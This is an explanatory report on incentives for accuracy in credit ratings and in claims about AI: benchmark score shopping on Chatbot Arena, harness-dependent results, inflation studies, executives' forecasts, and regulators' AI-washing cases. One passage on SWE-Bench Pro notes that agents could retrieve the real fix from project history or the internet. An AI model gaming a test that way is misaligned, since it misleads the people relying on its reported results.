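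According to Lucas, the rule has probably produced no unsolicited ratings. An agency would have to analyse a complicated security and keep its rating up to date for years without being paid. Access to data does not solve this free-rider problem.

More unsolicited ratings might have caused a different problem. *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2012) shows in a theoretical model that agencies can use such ratings as a threat. If borrowers who refuse to pay get an unfavourable rating anyway, others will pay more to avoid one. So it matters who pays for a second opinion, even when the borrower didn't ask for it.

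Congress had also tried to increase competition with a 2006 law that made it easier for new agencies to gain official recognition, and by 2023 ten agencies had it. A new agency without a track record has little to offer borrowers besides higher ratings. Lucas cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 30,000 ratings, which found that the newer agencies tended to rate structured securities higher than Moody's, S&P and Fitch did.

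### Making agencies easier to sue

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies. If inflated ratings could lead to expensive lawsuits, the agencies would have a financial reason to be careful, which might outweigh the fees from borrowers.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang studied company bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Ratings became lower, as one would expect if agencies were inflating them less, but they also became less informative. Agencies gave more low ratings to companies that did not go on to default, and investors learned less from downgrades.

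Lawsuits can have this effect because they punish only one kind of mistake. Investors may sue if a highly rated company defaults, but they rarely have grounds to sue if a poorly rated company repays its debts. Suppose an agency rates 100 companies below investment grade and 20 of them default. Its lawyers then advise caution, so it downgrades another 100 companies to below investment grade, of which two default. The agency has now warned investors about 22 defaults instead of 20. But only 11% of the companies with a low rating default, down from 20%, so a low rating is a weaker signal.

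The crisis had badly damaged the agencies' reputations, which might have made them more cautious after 2010 even without the new law. The two effects are hard to separate because the act covered all the large agencies at once. Still, the study found no sign that the threat of lawsuits had made ratings more accurate. The Gujarat bonus was better designed to encourage accuracy, because auditors lost money for readings that were too high as well as too low.

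### A board to assign the agencies

The US plan closest to the Gujarat reform was an amendment by Senator Al Franken, which the Senate passed in May 2010. A new board under the SEC would have chosen the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The borrower would still have paid, but it could no longer have rewarded a lenient agency by hiring it again. It could still have shopped for further ratings from agencies it preferred, but investors would have had at least one rating from an agency the borrower had not chosen.

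The final version of the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never created the board, so there are no results to compare with Gujarat's.

### Whether better incentives are enough

Lucas doubts that such a board would have made ratings more accurate, citing a period when S&P had almost no reason to please the banks that sold mortgage securities. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds, backed by loans to riskier borrowers, fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008. S&P still had to update its ratings of existing bonds, and the financial world was watching. If fees had been the only problem, those ratings should have quickly become realistic.

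In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a widely traded index would lose at least some of their value. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. In July, the analysts predicted that 257 bonds would lose everything. All 257 eventually did, but S&P rated 39 of them as investment grade when the analysts made that prediction.

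Lucas was an analyst at UBS until 2008 and helped write its research, so the comparison isn't neutral. It also features forecasters who turned out to be right. But market prices in April 2008 implied much the same. Insurance on the lowest investment-grade bonds in the index cost between 85% and 94% of their face value, which meant traders expected nearly all the money to be lost.

Lucas's explanation is that S&P had lost the ability to judge credit risk. For decades borrowers had paid for high ratings and regulations had obliged investors to use them, so good credit analysis brought in little extra business. A change in who pays does not by itself restore that ability, because the same people still work there.

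Another possible reason for S&P's slowness is that a large downgrade would have meant admitting that the original rating was wrong, just as investors were looking for someone to sue. Lucas considers whether S&P feared losing other business from the banks and argues convincingly that most of them couldn't have boycotted it, but does not rule out a fear of lawsuits. So the episode shows that ratings can stay inflated when there are no new fees to win, but it is weaker evidence that the analysts were incompetent.

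Lucas also warns that an agency with guaranteed work and a fixed fee may cut costs instead of improving its analysis. The Gujarat trial addressed this by rechecking the auditors' work and, in the second year, paying more for accuracy. A ratings board could similarly have a second agency rate a random sample of securities. This would expose an agency that was more lenient or careless than the others, but not mistakes they all shared. In 2008 even Fitch, which Lucas considers the most accurate agency on subprime bonds, rated them too high.

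Lucas would let borrowers keep paying for their ratings, but an agency could earn no more from those fees than it earned by selling research to investors. Lucas estimates that the agencies earn about 20 times as much from borrowers as from investors, so they would have to produce much better research or give up most of their income. Nobody has tried such a limit. It would give agencies a reason to hire good analysts, though it might also expose them to pressure from the investors who bought the research.

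The disagreement is partly about whether the checkers already have the skill to make accurate assessments. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure soot, so they could report honestly as soon as it was in their financial interest. A rating agency that has neglected its analysis for decades might need years to improve, even under a well-designed system.

The table compares these reforms with the 2003 settlement that separated stock analysts from investment bankers. "Same" means the reform did not change that part of the arrangement.

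| Reform | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks | Who is liable | Measured effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial, 2009–2010 | Random draw | Common pool, with a bonus for accuracy in year two | Engineering colleges | Same | False reports of compliance were about 5%, against 29% in the control group |
| Gujarat scheme from 2015 | Random draw | Plant, at a fixed price | No on-site rechecks as of 2019 | Same | Unclear; CAG found readings that did not match |
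| Egan-Jones covers companies that S&P rates | Egan-Jones decides whom to cover | Investors | Egan-Jones acts as a second opinion | Same | S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to credit risk |
| New York agreement, 2008 | Same | Bank pays for every preliminary review | Same | Same | No measurement; Lucas says banks avoid strict agencies |
| Rule 17g-5, 2010 | Same | Same | Agencies that the bank did not hire may do so | Same | Probably none, for lack of unsolicited ratings |
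| Dodd-Frank liability, 2010 | Same | Same | Same | Agencies, which investors can sue more easily | Lower but less informative ratings |
| Franken amendment, 2010 | Public board, for the first rating | Same | Same | Same | Never carried out |
| Analyst settlement, 2003 | Bank, without its investment bankers | Bank, without regard to banking revenue | Same | Same | Extra "buy" ratings for clients disappeared, but recommendations became less informative |

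## Do AI developers overstate what their models can do?

AI developers have sometimes published scores that made their models look better than they were, but much of the gap between their scores and outsiders' comes from running the tests differently. The broadest statistical check so far found slight inflation that could have been due to chance. Executives' forecasts have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

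The fairest test is to compare the developer's claim with an independent measurement of the same version of the model, doing the same tasks with the same tools. A single gap between the two may be due to chance, so showing bias requires comparing many claims this way.

A bold claim is not evidence of bias, because it may be true. In July 2025 the best AI scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A little over a year later, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

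### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and journalists and customers follow the ranking closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March, and university labs tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began investigating because one of those models seemed to be getting too few votes.

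Picking the best score from 27 versions is a form of shopping, as with credit ratings. If the versions were equally good, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high by luck alone. To measure how much luck affects a single score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of roughly 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 scores would be about 21 points too high. Four other models ranked between the two identical entries, which were only 17 points apart, so 21 points can move a model several places.

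Arena, which runs the site, estimates a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible, because more votes reduce the random error in each score. The highest score among 50 equally good versions should be about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Arena also points out that the gain shrinks as more people vote. If a model keeps its 3,000 test votes and gets another 3,000 after release, an 11-point gain from luck falls to 5.5 points. After 27,000 new votes, it falls to about one point.

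Singh and colleagues got much larger gains in a simulation, though they give the figure as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena fairly objects that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers chose. When versions differ in quality, part of the gain also comes from the developer finding its best version, not from luck. In another trial on the real site, two versions of a Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between.

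Arena first replied to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This disappointed Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, because the public still wouldn't learn about the versions that scored worse.

The reply doesn't fit what happened with Llama 4 either. Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in early April 2025, confusing users who thought it was worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.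 New votes can't correct this kind of error, because people are voting on a different model from the one that was released.

Developers also collect users' questions while testing models on Arena, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained a small model with and without Arena data. Adding the data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with questions similar to Arena's, but improved it little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

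Arena said it would start marking a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. It denied favouring large companies, and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further and publish every private score.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and advertised a record score on FrontierMath, a benchmark it had paid for. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3 came out, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy testing.

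Readers should have known about the funding when they first saw the score. A later test is better evidence than the secrecy of whether the score was too high. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, compared with OpenAI's headline figure of just over 25%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the set of problems had also changed between the two tests. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to Epoch's.

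OpenAI published both scores and promoted the higher one. A customer who expected 25% from the released model would have been disappointed, even though OpenAI may well have measured that score honestly.

### Coding scores

Developers' coding claims are easier to check because several groups run the same public test. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model gets a real software project and a description of a bug or a missing feature. Its fix counts if it passes new tests for the problem without breaking anything that worked before. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because models had increasingly been trained on material from the older test, SWE-bench Verified.

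To take the test, a model needs an agent program that lets it read files and run commands. Developers usually use their own program. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports results for models from different companies, all tested with the same simple program. It also tested OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's agent program. Scale Labs, which created the benchmark, publishes a third set of results on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page.

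| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, simple program | CAIS, Codex | Scale Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | – | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | – | 45.9% |

On the simple program, OpenAI's three models scored between 7 and 16 points below OpenAI's own figures. On Codex the gaps fell to between 0.3 and 3.7 points, so the choice of program accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. OpenAI's figures are still higher for all three models, but that would happen by chance one time in eight.

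Anthropic's figures are not consistently higher than independent measurements. CAIS measured Opus 4.6 at 3.3 points above Anthropic's claim, and it had no reason to flatter Anthropic, since it has publicly attacked the company's safety branding. Scale Labs measured a slightly higher score than OpenAI had claimed for GPT-5.4 and lower scores than Anthropic had claimed for both Claude models. Only the gap for Opus 4.5 exceeds Scale Labs' margin of error, which is about 3.6 points either way.

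Scores from outside evaluators can also change. Scale Labs first measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 23.3%. It later listed the same model at 41.8% in a table where most models can take up to 250 steps with no limit on cost.

Some test setups let a model look up the answer. CAIS found that agents could get the real fix from a project's version history or the internet, and it tried to block both routes. A developer that left them open could unintentionally report an inflated score.

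Readers can also easily mistake a difference between models for exaggeration. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer's self-reported score of 80.0% alongside a best result of about 60% from Scale Labs. The scores belong to different models, and Scale Labs had not tested the newest ones, so the roughly 20-point difference is not evidence that the developer exaggerated.

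The benchmark may have problems of its own. *SWE-bench Pro*, an August 2026 article by Hanks on the website of the coding-tool vendor Verdent, says that OpenAI had since audited the public tasks and withdrawn its recommendation.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The setup mattered even more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they score higher for using fewer actions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models itself, so its scores are independent of the developers.

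*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in OpenAI's, at a cost of about $19,000.

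TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That run again used OpenAI's features. In the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

Both numbers are accurate, and which one is more useful depends on the reader. Customers who build on OpenAI's software can use the extra features, so 100% is closer to what they would get. Customers choosing between companies need a test that is run under the same conditions for each one.

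OpenAI argued for its own setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the standard one. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups, clearly labeled.

People tended to drop the labels as they repeated the numbers. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra opened with Astra's 99.9% score, and many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra scored eight times as much as Sol in the standard setup, which was an enormous improvement, but the mixed comparison made it look like nearly 13 times. Many readers came away with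 an exaggerated idea of the improvement, much as small investors did when news items repeated a "buy" recommendation without its caveats.

### Claims to be the best

OpenAI's announcement also called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Claims like this are hard to check, and even the narrower claim that a model leads a benchmark often rests only on the highest average score. Suppose model A scores 60% on nine tests and 100% on a tenth, while model B scores 63% on all ten. A has the higher average, 64% against 63%, even though B scores higher on nine of the ten tests.

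Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked for weak leads of this kind on ten public leaderboards, comparing up to 20 top models on each in pairs. To pass, the model with the better average had to meet three fairly easy conditions:

- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its lead was not tiny compared with how much the lead varied from task to task.
- It stayed ahead even if someone removed the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most.

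In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one condition. On the language-model leaderboard that Oh examined most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, whose developers are the most likely to claim first place.

Revenue can't fully explain such claims. Oh's research also found that often more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences claim state-of-the-art results in their abstracts. Academics with no product to sell write many of those papers, though a record score can help their careers.

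### Do models do better on the benchmarks developers report?

Individual cases can't show how often developers inflate their results, because critics pick out the embarrassing ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for inflated results across many benchmarks at once. If developers train their models for particular tests, or report only the tests on which the models do well, models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers report than on the ones they don't.

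The difficulty is that some benchmarks are much harder than others. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by giving each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark would be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and gets closer to 100% as its capability rises. They then found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

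To look for inflation, Ho and colleagues took 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later. For each of nine, at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score. None had done so for the other ten. The researchers estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress. On a benchmark whose slope parameter, a, equals 1, that difference would raise a score from 50% to 53%.

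To check whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random and measured the gap each time. The random groups produced a gap at least as large as the original about 22% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this gap was not significant.

However, a study can easily miss an effect that is real but small. Ho and colleagues did not report the smallest inflation their test could reliably detect, but their results allow a rough estimate. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the 22% figure implies a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether it includes gaps in both directions or only one. With that much variation, a test like this would reach significance only about one time in five if the true inflation were 0.12 units.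 To be detected four times in five, the inflation would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress.

The result is therefore good evidence against very large inflation, but weak evidence against moderate inflation. The way Ho and colleagues sorted the benchmarks could also have hidden some inflation. They counted a benchmark as reported for every company's models if any developer had reported it even once. Many of the scores also came from Epoch AI's own tests, so the comparison could reveal that developers had trained for a benchmark, but it would miss developers who advertised scores from unusually favourable test setups.

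Google DeepMind paid for the study, and two of its five authors work there. The study's code is public, so others can repeat the analysis with newer models.

### Executives' forecasts

Executives also make claims about future models. Most are too vague to check, but these four, from leaders at four companies, were specific enough to compare with what happened.

| Who | When | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
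| Yann LeCun, Meta | January 2022 | Language models would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Too cautious |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too bold |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Too bold for the industry as a whole |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026 | Right |

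Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering questions like LeCun's. Musk's forecast was clearly wrong. Even in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup on games that ordinary people can solve.

Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. In October 2025 Google, an unusually heavy user of AI, said that AI was generating nearly half of its code. The same month, Amodei said his forecast had come true inside Anthropic, a much narrower claim than most listeners would have understood in March. Altman's forecast came true comfortably. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks.

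Forecasters with no commercial stake in AI have also been wrong about its progress, mostly by underestimating it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the result was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

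ARC Prize, which sells no models, had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games. With OpenAI's features switched on, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Extending the past trend gave a better forecast, but Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would still have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date because it was the hardest for their method, just before the first models that reason at length before they answer.

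Anyone who discounted Altman's forecast because OpenAI profits from such talk would have been further from the truth. Executives may still be biased, but four forecasts are far too few to measure bias, and people tend to remember the ones that proved spectacularly right or wrong. Nobody has kept a full record of AI executives' forecasts like the ones economists have for stock analysts.

The kind of forecast may also matter. The neutral forecasters underestimated progress on specific tests, which developers can work towards directly, while Musk and Amodei overestimated AI's general ability and how quickly other companies would adopt it. A high test score doesn't establish either general ability or rapid adoption.

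## Do AI vendors' accuracy claims survive testing?

When outsiders have closely checked AI vendors' accuracy claims, the claims have usually held only under narrower conditions than a buyer would expect. Such checks are rare. Several groups run the same public benchmarks on the leading models, but vendors who build products on those models often advertise a single accuracy figure that customers can't easily check. US regulators have punished some companies for false claims, mostly small ones whose AI barely worked or did not exist.

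### Legal research tools

Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, or "hallucinated". In 2023 and 2024, the two companies that dominate US legal research sold AI tools that they said would largely prevent hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the method behind its tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

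Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. This helps, but the search can return the wrong cases, and the model can misread a case even when it is relevant.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the tools with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't keep only the ones the tools got wrong. Some questions came from bar exams, and others concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts. The researchers graded every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

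| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out questions that a tool declined to answer or answered without citing sources. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on no more questions than Lexis+ AI did, but only because it gave so few complete answers. Its error rate was 17% of all questions but 46% of complete answers, and a vendor could honestly report either figure.

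LexisNexis's claim may have been literally true. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it gave a useless link to a real case that a different judge had decided. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also satisfy the claim. Real citations that don't support the answer can do more harm than invented ones, because a lawyer has to read the cited case to notice the error.

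The questions were not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so error rates in everyday work may have been different. The tools did best on questions that contained a false assumption, so trick questions don't explain the results. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after they had tested the old one. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal technology site, advises caution with the results for this reason. Another article on the site, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), describes fairly consistent improvement with each new generation of models. A law firm therefore can't use the 2024 figures to judge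 how often today's tools make mistakes.

Careful testing tends to lag behind the products. The study appeared in a journal in April 2025, about a year after the tests. Thomson Reuters had also refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, and provided it only after they published their first results. A vendor can nearly always reply that a critical study tested an old version, and may well be right.

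### An AI-text detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and other material. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, investigated. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built nor tested the AI model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the model scored 98.3% on academic text.

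Workado marketed the tool mainly for advertising copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text. The model's best overall accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado could choose the most flattering of several honest results, as borrowers do when they shop for ratings.

The FTC then simplified the numbers in a way that made the tool look worse than it was. In April 2025 the FTC announced that the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", and an official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not the share of all texts it classified correctly.

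If half the texts in the students' test were AI-written and both figures came from that test, the model must have been right about 95.8% of the human-written texts, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would have wrongly flagged about 4% of them, whereas a coin toss would flag half. Workado's claim was still badly misleading, but a customer who believed the FTC's headline would also have misjudged what the tool could do.

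The FTC made its order final in August 2025. Workado did not have to pay anything, but it must have good evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that when the company makes such a claim on its website, it must also describe the evidence there within a day. This remedy is sensible because customers could then see whether the test texts resemble their own.

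### How an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

An AI-text detector that is right about 98% of texts can still be wrong about half of those it flags if few of the texts are AI-written. Buyers can't tell from an advertised accuracy rate alone how often a flag will be wrong.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 2% of them. The detector correctly classifies 98% of the AI-written essays and 98% of the human-written ones.

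| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| All essays | 200 | 9,800 |
| Flagged | 196 | 196 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,604 |

The detector flags 392 essays, but students wrote 196 of them without AI. It wrongly flags only 2% of human-written essays, but students wrote so many of the essays themselves that it flags as many wrongly as correctly. If AI had written half of all the essays, the same detector would flag 4,900 correctly and 100 wrongly, so 98% of its flags would be right.

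In general, the share of flagged texts that are really AI-written is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all texts that are AI-written (the base rate), s is the share of AI-written texts the detector catches, and f is the share of human-written texts it flags by mistake. A vendor can measure s and f, but p depends on the customer. With the rates estimated above for Workado's model, 53.2% and 4.2%, the university would catch 106 AI-written essays and falsely flag about 412 others, so four out of five accusations would be wrong.

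Overall accuracy is particularly uninformative here because people wrote 98% of these essays, so a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

### Hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies sells AI software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), claims like this led four major Texas hospitals to give the company their patients' data.

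The company told Healthcare Dive that it looked for these errors by having a second AI compare a random sample of summaries with the medical records. A doctor reviewed a summary only if the second AI suspected a severe hallucination. The measured error rate therefore depends on what the company considers severe and on how many errors the second AI misses. If it misses half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured one.

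A rate this low is also very hard for a customer to verify. If severe errors occurred once in 100,000 summaries, a hospital that checked 300,000 would still have a 5% chance of finding none, so finding none would only just support the claim at the usual standard of evidence. A ward with 30 patients and one summary per patient a day would need about 27 years to produce 300,000 summaries.

After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General's Office called Pieces Technologies' figures "likely inaccurate", which is a weaker finding than a measurement of a different rate. Pieces denied this, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In the 2024 settlement, the company paid nothing but agreed to disclose its products' accuracy and explain to hospital staff how far to rely on them. The settlement did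 not resolve whether the advertised rate was true, so this case is much weaker evidence of exaggeration than the other two.

### What regulators have punished

Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", after "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a product's environmental benefits. In the United States, the SEC deals with claims that mislead investors and the FTC with claims that mislead customers, including other businesses. The table lists some of their main cases since 2024. *The First Real Test* (2026), by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, describes the first three.

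| Company | Agency | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions | SEC, March 2024 | The two investment advisers advertised AI abilities they did not have | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
| Kubient | SEC, September 2024 | Its chief executive invented results for software that detects advertising fraud | The chief executive pleaded guilty in a criminal case and got a year and a day in prison |
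| Nate | SEC, April 2025 | People did the work that its founder credited to AI | The founder pleaded not guilty to criminal charges |
| Workado | FTC, April 2025 | It had no evidence of 98% accuracy on ordinary text | No payment; it must have evidence for future claims |
| Air AI | FTC, August 2025 | It deceived small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds | A 2026 settlement with a ban on selling business opportunities |
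| Cox Media Group and two other firms | FTC, May 2026 | They lied about using AI to listen in on people's conversations and target ads | $930,000 in total |
| GenesisAI | SEC, August 2026 | It misstated its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand | Settled |

Most of these cases involve lies rather than optimistic measurements. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million for a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases "without human intervention". Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was "effectively zero", because contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Nate also allegedly prioritised investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly. If so, investors who tested the app by buying something would have become more confident in it.

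The FTC said that Cox Media Group's ad-targeting service would have broken the law even if it had worked as advertised, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026).

In some cases, AI is only a way to attract investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the SEC alleges that two shell companies used a fake AI trading platform to steal $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. The GenesisAI case was about ordinary business figures, not what the company's AI could do. Counting cases like these as AI washing makes exaggeration about the technology look more common than the evidence shows.

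The FTC began a campaign called Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five cases. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of them concerned a much older kind of fraud, selling business opportunities with false promises of income.

Another of the five was against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the company, under a White House plan to remove burdens on AI innovation. The FTC had objected that customers might use the tool to write fake reviews, but had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what the tool could do, so the decision was not a retreat from policing accuracy claims. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive people about their AI's abilities.

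### What enforcement cases can show

These cases can't show how many vendors exaggerate, and even the number of cases is unclear. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counted more than a dozen FTC cases linked to AI washing in 2025, while another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), counted three over deceptive AI marketing from April 2025 to February 2026. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from what each firm counts as a claim about AI.

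Regulators also have to choose which cases to bring, because they can't bring many. The SEC took 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Proving that a company's AI did not exist is much easier than proving that "nearly zero" was a misleading description of a 33% error rate. The cases therefore include a higher share of outright fraud than AI marketing as a whole, and probably underrepresent the selective but technically true claims that the tests of legal tools exposed.

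Settlements provide little evidence about what happened, because companies usually settle without admitting or denying the allegations. They settle partly to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so an innocent company might settle too. Settlements also leave it unclear how much exaggeration the law allows. Quinn Emanuel expected Saniger's case to be the first over AI claims to go to trial, and a verdict could help clarify that limit. But the allegations are so extreme that it may not do much to clarify how the law treats milder exaggeration.

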